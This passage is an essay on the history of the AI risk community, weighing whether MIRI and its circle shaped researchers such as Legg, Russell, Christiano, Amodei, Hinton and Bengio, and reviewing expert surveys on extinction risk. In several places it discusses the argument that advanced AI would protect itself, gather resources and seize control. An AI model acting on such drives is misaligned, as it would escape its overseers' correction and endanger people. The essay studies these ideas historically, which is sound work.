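Five of the ten names belong to two groups of colleagues. Hutter, Legg and Schmidhuber had all worked at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Switzerland, where Hutter supervised Legg's doctorate. Shanahan and Davison were both professors at Imperial College and jointly supervised a student. Because colleagues talk to one another, these are not five independent opinions, although there is no evidence of which of them, if any, persuaded the others.

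Davison described how he came to the subject in *Singularity Indicators*, a page he kept on his university website from 2008 to 2012. He began to take the singularity seriously in 2006, and credited rapid progress in his own field, computer vision, and books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he found sensational but overall extremely compelling. Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, spoke at MIRI's first Singularity Summit that year, but he was an optimist and fell outside the AI risk community as defined here. In April 2011 Davison and Shanahan went together to a film about Kurzweil at the Science Museum in London. Davison could not find holes in the main argument, but he remained less optimistic than Kurzweil about the outcome.

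Three months later, Davison gave a short presentation on the singularity at a small meeting of leading roboticists in Berlin and asked what they thought. Most were "highly sceptical". They knew how far robots were from handling everyday objects, and they doubted that faster computers would help much. Davison thought general AI might be a question of scale, and that the software could "drop into place relatively easily" once the hardware existed. The success of large neural networks has since made his guess look better than theirs. At the time, he was a respected member of the field making the argument to his peers without help from MIRI, and he failed to persuade most of them.

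### Shane Legg and the institute

Legg has the longest record of contact with the community of anyone on the list. Around 2000 he worked for a start-up run by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build human-level AI directly, and he later suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for that aim. He has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him in about 2001 that human-level AI might arrive within a few decades. In 2006 he attacked Yudkowsky's central idea in a blog post titled "Friendly AI is Bunk".

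His academic work was on what it means for a machine to be intelligent. In 2007 he and Hutter proposed a formula that scores an agent π by how well it does across every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

*V* is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The sum runs over all environments.

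An agent with a high score can achieve almost any goal built into its rewards, and the formula doesn't favor goals that are good for people. Legg concluded in his thesis a year later that if absolute power were possible, "a superintelligent machine would come close", and that preparing carefully might both avert disaster and bring about an age of prosperity. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for this research in 2008.

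In August 2010 Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit. Peter Thiel, who was funding much of the institute's work, held a party for speakers at his house. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Legg and Hassabis pitched Thiel their plans for a company there. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman that autumn, and Thiel's fund became one of its first investors. In a 2011 Q&A for LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease.

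The AI risk community and established AI researchers influenced each other. Hutter had described the agent that would get the highest possible score on the formula, though no real computer could run that agent. MIRI's researchers used it as the starting point for several papers in 2014 and 2015 because it reasons as if it were outside the world it acts on, whereas a real machine is part of that world. MIRI therefore took up a theory from established AI researchers, though a highly mathematical one. The community in turn gave Legg a prize, an audience and an introduction to a source of funding. It is less clear whether it also gave him his concern about AI. He was already in AI research when he began arguing with Yudkowsky, he has credited Kurzweil with his expectations about timing, and the argument in his thesis follows naturally from his own definition of intelligence.

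DeepMind's founders acted on the concern. According to Alexander, they made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014, and all three signed CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which Russell had drafted for FLI. Legg and Hutter have kept working on the subject. In June 2026 they and twelve others wrote *From AGI to ASI*, a paper on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026).

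Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, also had early contact with the institute. He spoke at its 2007 summit, and his 2008 paper on the drives of advanced AI endorsed Yudkowsky's call for Friendly AI. But the community learned more from him than he did from it. His argument that advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources became one of the community's standard arguments, and Bostrom later named the idea "instrumental convergence".

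### Why ten names cannot show a share of the field

A list like Alexander's refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher takes the danger seriously, since a single counterexample is enough. Grace (2017) argued in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a collection of quotations can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, but that readers can't tell from it how opinion is distributed without knowing how many prominent researchers there are and which of their opinions get published.

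Suppose 1,000 people met Alexander's standard of prestige. If 2% of them shared the concern, he would have had 20 to choose from. If 40% did, he would have had 400. He could have published the same ten names in either case, so his list doesn't show how common the concern was. The sceptics' list, headed by Ng and LeCun, doesn't show how common scepticism was either.

It is also not obvious which list LeCun and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, belong on. Alexander quoted LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions, though there was plenty of time. Horvitz thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small.

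### What Bostrom's own survey found

FHI had already surveyed opinions on AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire between November 2012 and May 2013 to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term to avoid words that respondents might associate with one camp.

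| Group | Asked | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw a 31% chance of harm to humanity, which includes the 13% they gave to an outcome that was bad on balance. The 31% figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the general intelligence conferences, which Bostrom's institute had helped to organise, supplied 42% of the answers and were the most pessimistic. Respondents from the Greek association and the most-cited authors together gave catastrophe an average chance of about 7%. The most-cited authors alone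 gave any bad outcome a 21% chance.

Some people refused to answer because they thought the subject was silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To check whether non-respondents would have answered differently, they picked 28 of them and pressed them by email. Three responded, and their predicted dates for human-level AI were no later overall than everyone else's. Three people are too few to show whether non-respondents differed, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their dates, not their views on risk.

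The respondents also said which kinds of research they thought would contribute most to such a machine. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks with 40% and large datasets with 36%. Only 21% chose logic-based systems, which MIRI favoured. So most of the people Bostrom surveyed did not share MIRI's preference, but few of them foresaw how completely neural networks trained on large datasets would dominate the field.

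### A better sample in 2016

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, ran a larger survey with colleagues in 2016. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two major machine learning conferences, and 352 (about 22%) answered. They showed respondents Russell's argument that a capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous, rather than Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's version. Slate Star Codex described Russell's version as the same argument in normal-sounding, non-threatening language.

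In Grace's survey, 70% of respondents thought Russell had identified a real and at least moderately important problem, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. 63% considered working on it now less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8% considered it more valuable. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, close to the 8% given by the most-cited authors Bostrom surveyed.

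Most of these researchers therefore accepted the argument and thought it could wait. Their reason was presumably timing, but their forecasts changed greatly with the question. They gave 2062 as the year with a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2139 when asked the same about every occupation. They expected machines to need nearly fifty years to do original mathematical research and eighty to do AI research. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by October 2026 it had become very hard to name a task that AI researchers would confidently say AI was a long way from doing.

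The AI risk community's argument had not relied on human-level AI arriving early. Alexander pointed out in 2015 that Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected it later than the scientists in Bostrom's survey did. They disagreed with the field about how long before its arrival work on the risk should start.

Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, later wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that both surveys were vulnerable to response bias, since people who find the subject stupid may not reply. He also wrote that 5% of Grace's experts predicted an extremely bad outcome, which confuses a probability with a share of people. A typical researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance is predicting that it will not happen.

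### Surveys since ChatGPT

Grace repeated the survey in 2023 with a much larger sample, 2,778 of roughly 20,000 authors. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. The mean on the most quoted version was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the survey leaned towards alarm.

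Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that worried researchers might be three times as likely to answer. If so, half the respondents would be worried when only a quarter of the field was. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that few people stopped when they reached the questions on extinction, and that the median was also 5% among those who had barely thought about the subject. The last point is the most convincing, since people who have hardly considered a risk are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire because of it.

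*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. It surveyed audience members who had chosen to spend an evening at a Harvard discussion of the subject. Before the discussion, their mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%.

In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 authors to take part in a survey and analysed 4,260 replies (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common answers. 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

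O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that their London survey had a 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own survey, and that they reported no attempt to reduce nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

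The two results are compatible, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Together they suggest that many AI researchers accept that a catastrophe is possible, but few make it their main concern. The London team nevertheless thinks the community's language has spread. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the language of existential risk has grown out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into something more mainstream.

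Support for safety research has grown more clearly. In 2016, 47% of Grace's respondents wanted society to give it more priority, compared with 68% in a similar survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 70% in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2021 survey's definition of safety research included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which an engineer could favour without being concerned about superintelligence. Respondents to the newest survey went further. More than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, Sandle (2026) reported that November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

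None of these surveys shows who persuaded whom. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest. Of the 111 experts it covers, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, but it is equally possible that people who are already worried are the ones who read them. Most of these experts agreed that researchers should be concerned without having heard the term for one of the community's central ideas.

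### Warnings older than the community

Turing, Wiener and Good all warned about intelligent machines decades before Yudkowsky began writing. In a 1951 lecture, which Alexander quotes under the wrong title, Turing said that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, came closer to the modern argument. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. In a 1960 article in Science, Wiener took this as a sign that machines could escape their makers' understanding, and might act too fast for anyone to step in. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".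 Russell described the same problem 54 years later as value alignment. Samuel replied to Wiener in the same journal that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, an argument that sceptics were still making in various forms in 2015.

Good's 1965 essay opened by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good wrote in a 1998 autobiographical note that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Good wrote this two years before MIRI was founded, and MIRI's founder built on his argument.

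Ordinary researchers also took the question seriously. In 1973 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom later recovered it. He had asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

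If that was typical, AI researchers were more willing to discuss the danger in the early 1970s than in the 2000s, when Russell found his colleagues uninterested. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an essay by an AI academic, offers a reason. After AI failed to deliver what its early enthusiasts had promised, funding collapsed in periods known as AI winters, and researchers learned to stick to rigorous results and avoid predictions. LeCun was still warning in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times". The community's members had no grants or reputations in AI to protect, so they could keep asking a question that the profession had learned to avoid. Doing so was a real service, even if others had asked the question first.

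### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

The two most eminent converts, Hinton and Bengio, came later. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Hinton left Google that month so that he could speak freely. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. One reason, he told MIT Technology Review, was that a large language model had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but held far more knowledge than any one person, so its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Another was that identical copies of a model could share whatever each of them learned, which people cannot do.

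Hinton cited no argument from the AI risk community for this change, and he had long known of its concerns. In a New Yorker profile of Bostrom published in November 2015, the two men talk at a meeting in London. Hinton says that he doesn't expect advanced AI before 2070 and that he belongs to "the camp that is hopeless" because governments would use it to terrorise people. He carries on, he says, because the prospect of discovery is "too sweet". So he already thought the technology could be terrible, and what had changed by 2023 was his estimate of when it would come. Once he was worried, he did use an argument like Omohundro's, that a machine able to set its own subgoals will soon find that getting more control is a useful one. He may have picked that up from the community or worked it out for himself.

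Bengio's account is similar. In 2015 LeCun cited him to support the view that there was "quite a bit of time". In spring 2023 Bengio signed an open letter from FLI that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He explained on his website that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, but the unexpected acceleration of AI had changed his mind. Later that year he wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm.

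Bengio too had been close to people who held the community's views, such as David Krueger, who trained at Bengio's institute in Montreal. Conversations there may have made Bengio quicker to reach his conclusion in 2023, but they had not been enough to persuade him earlier. The community also organised much of what he and Hinton signed, which gave them a platform, whether or not it helped change their minds.

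Bengio has since gone further than Hinton in trying to build an alternative. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence written for governments, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. This design is close to the question-answering machine that Steinhardt and Amodei defended to Yudkowsky in 2013.

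## Did the community later claim these researchers as its own?

Critics say that the AI risk community later counted Russell, Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei as its own. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what people in the community said about them. Saying that the researchers agree with the community takes no credit for their views, since anyone can say that of a stranger. Saying that the community persuaded them takes credit for changing their minds. Calling them members is the strongest claim, because a group can list a member's work among its own achievements.

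### Russell's agreement, 2013 and 2014

In October 2013 MIRI quoted the textbook's passages on Friendly AI and wrote that it was "happy to see MIRI's work getting such mainstream academic exposure". The work was mainly Yudkowsky's 2008 paper, so it was fair to call it MIRI's, and "exposure" accurately describes a citation. MIRI did not say that it had persuaded anyone. It also mentioned that Russell had organised a panel on the effects of AI at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where Sandberg of FHI was one of the speakers. Russell had therefore dealt with a member of the broad community some months before he joined CSER's board, though on a panel he had organised himself.

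A year later, LessWrong discussed Russell's Edge essay on the myths about AI. The member who reposted it called it an extraordinarily good introduction to the issue. Another found it striking that an entirely respectable researcher was saying something so close to MIRI's view, and asked whether he had ever dealt with the institute. This commenter wrote that it was a major accomplishment if MIRI had helped to convince him, and that even if he had got there alone, MIRI deserved credit for arguing the point earlier, when few respectable people would. The commenter congratulated the institute "in either case" and promised to trust it more. Two people replied by pointing to the 2009 textbook. One took it to show that Russell had more or less agreed with MIRI for quite some time, and the other that he very likely knew its arguments, but neither reported a meeting between Russell and the institute.

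The commenter is partly right. People who argue for an unpopular view before respectable people hold it take a risk, and they deserve some credit if the view turns out to be right. Independent agreement is also good evidence that a view is right. Suppose a reader gives MIRI's argument a 50% chance of being sound, and thinks a senior researcher working alone would reach the same conclusion 30% of the time if it is sound and 10% of the time if it is not. Learning that one did so should raise the reader's probability to 75%. A researcher's agreement is weaker evidence if advocates persuaded them, because skilful advocates also win people over to unsound arguments. If advocates would persuade a researcher 30% of the time when the argument is sound and 20% of the time when it is not, the probability would rise only to 60%.

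The mistake is to treat being right and having influence as the same kind of credit. Whether Russell had been in contact with MIRI should have affected the two in opposite ways. If he reached his view alone, MIRI was more likely to be right but had not influenced him. If MIRI persuaded him, it had influence, but his agreement was weaker evidence that it was right. The phrase "in either case" counts both as reasons to think more highly of MIRI, so its reputation rises whatever the answer.

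The commenter also left out the cases that should lower the estimate. On the same figures, one senior researcher who thinks about the question alone and does not reach MIRI's conclusion should cut the 50% to about 44%. In 2014, AI had far more researchers like that than researchers like Russell. Yudkowsky had taught the forum's readers in a 2007 essay that if an observation would raise your confidence, failing to make it has to lower your confidence. MIRI was also first only in a limited sense, since Russell had raised the question in print five years before the institute existed.

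Another reader thought Russell's wording could help MIRI get a hearing in industry. The reader expected that companies would soon want proof that a self-modifying program still pursued its original goal, and that they would more readily fund "goal alignment" than an institute worried about the fate of humanity. By the following summer MIRI was calling its own subject "AI alignment". There is no evidence that the comment had any effect, but the community's vocabulary was moving towards Russell's.

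### What MIRI said in 2015

In its review of 2014, published in March 2015, MIRI wrote that several contributors to Edge's latest annual question had expressed views "basically aligned with MIRI's thinking", including Russell, Tallinn, Tegmark, Omohundro and Bostrom. This was again a statement of agreement, and the only person MIRI called its own was Yudkowsky. MIRI also credited most of the year's surge in public attention to other people, including Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. None of this suggests that it was trying to claim Russell.

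In July 2015, MIRI's new director, Soares, announced in *An Astounding Year* that Russell and Selman had become official research advisers to MIRI in the previous few weeks. He wrote that he had arrived at FLI's Puerto Rico conference that January expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but had found a consensus forming that there was work to do. He told long-standing donors that "a sizable amount of our current momentum can plausibly be traced back" to exchanges at early summits or on blogs.

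That is a hedged claim of persuasion that includes no names. It fits DeepMind well. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Peter Thiel for his book *The Infinity Machine*, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement of the company "meant a lot" to Thiel, whose fund became an early investor. There is no similar evidence that a summit or a blog led Russell to take up AI risk.

During that summer's fundraiser, Maxwell Fritz, a trader, remarked that MIRI's pitches played up famous people who took AI seriously, when what mattered was whether those people believed in MIRI. MIRI replied in *Assessing our past and potential impact* that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were responsible for much of the early thinking about smarter-than-human AI, and that credit for the recent popularity of safety research was "shared" between MIRI, FHI, FLI, Russell, Tallinn and others. It added that Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Tallinn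 were all MIRI advisers, and that Tallinn named MIRI as a key source for his views.

MIRI made no such statement about Russell's views, so its staff evidently knew the difference. But the same passage says that the 2009 textbook, which Russell co-wrote, cites Yudkowsky's ideas "prominently", and a donor reading quickly could easily conclude that Russell had learned the subject from him. The passage also places Russell in an "existential-risk-conscious cluster", while MIRI hoped to recruit specialists "from outside the existential risk community". So by the summer of 2015 MIRI did count him as an insider, and this was fair because he had agreed to advise it. The claim covers what he did from then on, and gives MIRI no credit for his becoming convinced by 2013 or for his work on inverse reinforcement learning.

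On its introductory page, MIRI later quoted a talk in which Russell compared AI safety to containment in nuclear fusion, and described its mission as "in line with" the talk. MIRI was expressing agreement with Russell and using his reputation to support its own.

### Alexander in 2020 and 2023

When Alexander reviewed *Human Compatible* on Slate Star Codex in January 2020, he valued it partly as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served that purpose until then, but Bostrom was a philosopher. Alexander asked readers who had never lost sleep over the problem to take his word that Russell and people like him deserved their gratitude, but he did not claim Russell as one of the community's own.

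Alexander also observed that Russell was defending a much weaker proposition than Bostrom's: if progress continues, machines will some day become smarter than people, and maybe we should worry about it. Russell's argument did not require a sudden leap in ability or swarms of tiny robots. Saying that Russell "agrees with" the community can therefore be misleading, because someone can accept his argument and still reject several things that Yudkowsky considers essential. Alexander sent technically minded readers to Yudkowsky's criticism of the cooperative game.

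Russell also drew on the community, in a small way, for a summary of opinion in his own profession. The chapter on objections in his book ends with a remark by Scott Alexander, the community's best-known blogger, that sceptics and believers about AI risk recommend almost the same thing. The index has entries for Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex.

Alexander made his strongest claim in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive and taken him back. Many people blamed effective altruists, and Alexander (2023) replied with *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, which listed the movement's achievements. Alongside campaigns for caged hens and pigs, he credited it with the foundations of interpretability and with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that includes Christiano's 2017 work on human preferences. He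 called RLHF the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. He also said that the movement had founded the field of AI safety and built it up "from nothing" to the point where Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and hundreds of others had endorsed it.

The claim about RLHF is the strongest, since Christiano was a member long before 2017 and Amodei probably was. But two of the 2017 paper's six authors, Tom Brown and Miljan Martic, have no recorded tie to the community, and academics such as Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin were already training programs on people's feedback by 2009. The claim about interpretability is weaker because it depends heavily on Olah, who has no recorded tie to the community before 2016. The phrase "from nothing" leaves out Wiener, Good and Russell. Hinton and Bengio later endorsed the field's concern, but they attribute their change of mind to the speed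 of progress in AI.

Other members of the movement criticised the post. The forecaster Eli Lifland agreed that it showed effective altruism had done some really good things, but not that the movement had been good for the world on balance, and Alexander conceded a mistake. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum had a related argument over *The AI people have been right a lot*. One doubted that the safety community had made any difference to interpretability, since companies have a commercial reason to understand their own products. Another replied by comparing each company's safety rating with how often other researchers cited its work. Such a comparison can show that the more safety-minded companies do more of this research, but not what they would have done without the community.

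### Admitting and denying that they missed deep learning

Members of the community have also argued about its failure to foresee deep learning, a debate in which one would expect defenders to mention the people who had learned machine learning. In a 2021 forum exchange, a critic wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost. A MIRI representative replied that this was "straightforwardly true in two different ways". First, Yudkowsky had not predicted how important neural networks would be, and had expected approaches other than neural networks or old-fashioned hand-written logic to reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go. Second, MIRI believed that deep learning could not be made safe and had bet on finding safer designs, though it thought this would probably fail. The representative added that losing the bet gave MIRI no reason to be more hopeful about making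 deep networks safe.

In the same exchange, the critic brought up Russell's work as a reproach, asking whether the MIRI representative had never heard of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The representative found the question odd and suggested more likely reasons for not being impressed by the work, such as thinking it wasn't a large advance or thinking it was "MIRI-ish". The critic treated Russell as a rival to MIRI, while the representative left open the possibility that his work was in MIRI's own style. Neither used him as proof that MIRI had engaged with machine learning.

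A well-known LessWrong writer conceded less in 2023, arguing that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. According to the writer, Yudkowsky had objected that nobody would understand them well enough to trust them, which was still true. His real error was about timing, and almost everyone except Legg had made it too. The writer also criticized Amodei, a relative latecomer, saying that his 2013 idea of an AI that would simply answer questions had aged badly. Another reader objected that chatbots had turned out to be rather like that. Yudkowsky himself admitted more when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him that year whether his intuition had been wrong. He said yes, because GPT-4 had gone beyond where he thought its methods could lead.

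The excuse about timing is reasonable for 2008, when neural networks had achieved little beyond reading handwritten digits. It is much weaker for October 2013, when Steinhardt told Yudkowsky in person that neural networks were the hottest thing around. Neither the representative nor the writer answered the charge by citing Steinhardt or Christiano as members who had learned the subject. Perhaps they took the question to be about MIRI alone, in which case citing the two men would not have answered it.

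### Members who disown the researchers and their companies

By 2026 some members were describing the move into machine learning as the community's great mistake. *What Just Happened?* (Ngo 2026) makes this case most fully. Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and now does theoretical research of the kind MIRI pioneered. In his account, MIRI founded the field, academic machine learning had something like an immune response to its ideas about advanced AI, and funders then passed MIRI over for people with more prestige. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre more than ten times what it gave MIRI. The next year it gave MIRI less than a tenth of its AI safety spending and gave OpenAI $30 million.

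Ngo mentions Russell here mainly as a beneficiary of money that Ngo thinks should have gone to MIRI. He does not call Russell an opponent, and he refers readers to *Human Compatible* for an account of the profession's bad arguments. But he counts Russell's centre among the prestigious institutions that Karnofsky preferred to "the rationalists who had laid out the case" for the risk, which places Russell outside the group that Ngo thinks deserved the credit.

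Ngo praises Christiano's early work but criticises his later work. He lists the 2013 paper on truth and probability among the early community's great achievements, and reports a logic professor's opinion that it belongs in every textbook. In a second post, *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he faults Christiano for joining OpenAI and never criticising it publicly while there. He also faults Amodei, whom he calls "still new to the field" in 2016, for pushing to build ever larger language models. He argues that their work in the name of safety mostly made AI more powerful, and that RLHF led through OpenAI's InstructGPT to ChatGPT.

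Both Alexander's praise and Ngo's blame assume that RLHF mattered a great deal to ChatGPT. Christiano doubts this, because he thinks the effect would have been much the same if OpenAI had instead trained the model on examples of good conversation. If Christiano is right, both the praise and the blame are overstated. Ngo answers with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the output of a small model trained with RLHF to that of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

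Ngo's criticism implies that the people he blames belonged to the alignment community. He says the community planned to make safety advance faster than capability and ended up doing the opposite, and only people who shared that plan could have betrayed it. A disclosure by Open Philanthropy supports him. It said that its advisers Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Whatever Amodei was in 2013, it is hard to call him an outsider to the broad community by 2017.

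Replies to Ngo were mixed. Wei Dai, one of LessWrong's earliest contributors, objected that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, so more money in 2016 would have paid for that. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan by then, and Dai cited a statement from about 2013 and what Jessica Taylor had later told him. Another commenter thought events had "resoundingly vindicated" the outlook of Amodei and Christiano, if not in every detail. A third found the phrase "alignment community" confusing because it leads readers to treat a loose collection of people as one agent that can be guilty of something. This is a good objection, and it applies equally when the phrase is used to give credit.

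Other members have distanced themselves more clearly from the companies. In September 2021, while discussing whom he could work with, Yudkowsky described Anthropic as "a package deal" and doubted that it wanted to do much beyond building larger networks. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications for years, has faulted effective altruists for supplying early money and talent to two of the leading AI companies. Alexander has replied to this view that the technology would have arrived anyway, since computing would still have become cheaper, and training a model equal to GPT-2 now costs about $20. This defence is plausible, but if others would soon have built these systems, others would probably have found a way to make them follow instructions too, which weakens the claim to credit for that in the 2023 list.

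The researchers have also distanced themselves somewhat from the community. Olah presented "Concrete Problems" as a change from hypothetical and speculative discussion. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei wrote that he was often put off by the way many public figures on AI risk talk, as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), he warned against thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way, though he allowed that many people had thought about them soberly for years. Amodei has good reasons to say this as the head of a company whose customers include governments and banks, and his later remarks don't change his position in 2013. They do show that he would no longer describe himself as part of the community.

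### Where outside scholars draw the boundary

Scholars who study the field from outside usually count more people as part of it than its members do. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) look at how a group comes to share standards for what counts as knowledge. They argue that the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. These ideas spread through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues exclude researchers who work on present-day harms, whom they treat as belonging to parallel communities.

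By this measure, Christiano and Steinhardt belonged to the community from their first forum comments, and "Concrete Problems" helped the group grow. Leike's interview with 80,000 Hours on how to enter the field is a fair example of the career advice. People with university posts can also belong. Announcing a talk at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), Ahmed noted that members had spread through industry, academia and policy organisations, and that this secures them a continuing voice.

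In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together seven movements by intellectual descent, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build general AI. Yudkowsky, Legg and Amodei did share meetings, funders and assumptions, though quarrels among members obscure this. But descent is a loose test, because it groups companies founded to build general AI safely with people who want to halt AI. It also provides little evidence about whether a given researcher learned anything from the others.

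People who complain that the field is closed to outsiders draw its boundary in much the same place. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky and MIRI, and observes that companies and non-profits increasingly do the work in place of universities. That description covers Amodei's company, Christiano's research centre and Steinhardt's laboratory. A critic who makes this complaint has trouble also saying that these people were outsiders whom the community wrongly claimed, because a field that took its leading figures from outside can't have been so closed. Calling them insiders, however, concedes that the community produced researchers who knew machine learning. The critic could reply that they were outsiders in 2013 and insiders by 2020. This works passably for Russell but fails for Christiano and Steinhardt, whose first forum comments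 date from 2010.

How much of the field the community founded also depends on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition, on which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI, against the habit of confining the term to catastrophes from future systems. Their definition includes work on biased or unreliable software, much of it by people who had never heard of MIRI, so Alexander's claim that the community "founded the field" would be plainly false. On the narrower definition, the claim deserves to be taken seriously, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone else to make catastrophe from future AI something that people studied full-time.

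### The argument that the community engaged

Defenders seldom set their case out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Researchers with real expertise in machine learning took up AI risk and did important work on it.
2. The community had dealings with them before they did that work.
3. Those dealings helped to bring the work about.
4. Helping to bring such work about is a way of engaging with machine learning.

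If all four are true, the community engaged with machine learning.

Critics can question the researchers' expertise. In October 2013 Steinhardt was in the second year of his doctorate and Amodei was a biophysicist, so Russell was the only established figure among those the defenders usually name. Defenders reply that expertise matters at the time of the work, and nobody doubts that the researchers were experts when they wrote the 2016 and 2017 papers. That is right, but it means the experts include several people the community had known before they were experts.

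The evidence of earlier dealings is solid for the younger researchers but thin for Russell, consisting of a citation, a panel and whatever he read. Defenders can leave him out, since the premise doesn't need every case, but they would lose their most impressive example and the only one who was a senior member of the field when he took up the subject.

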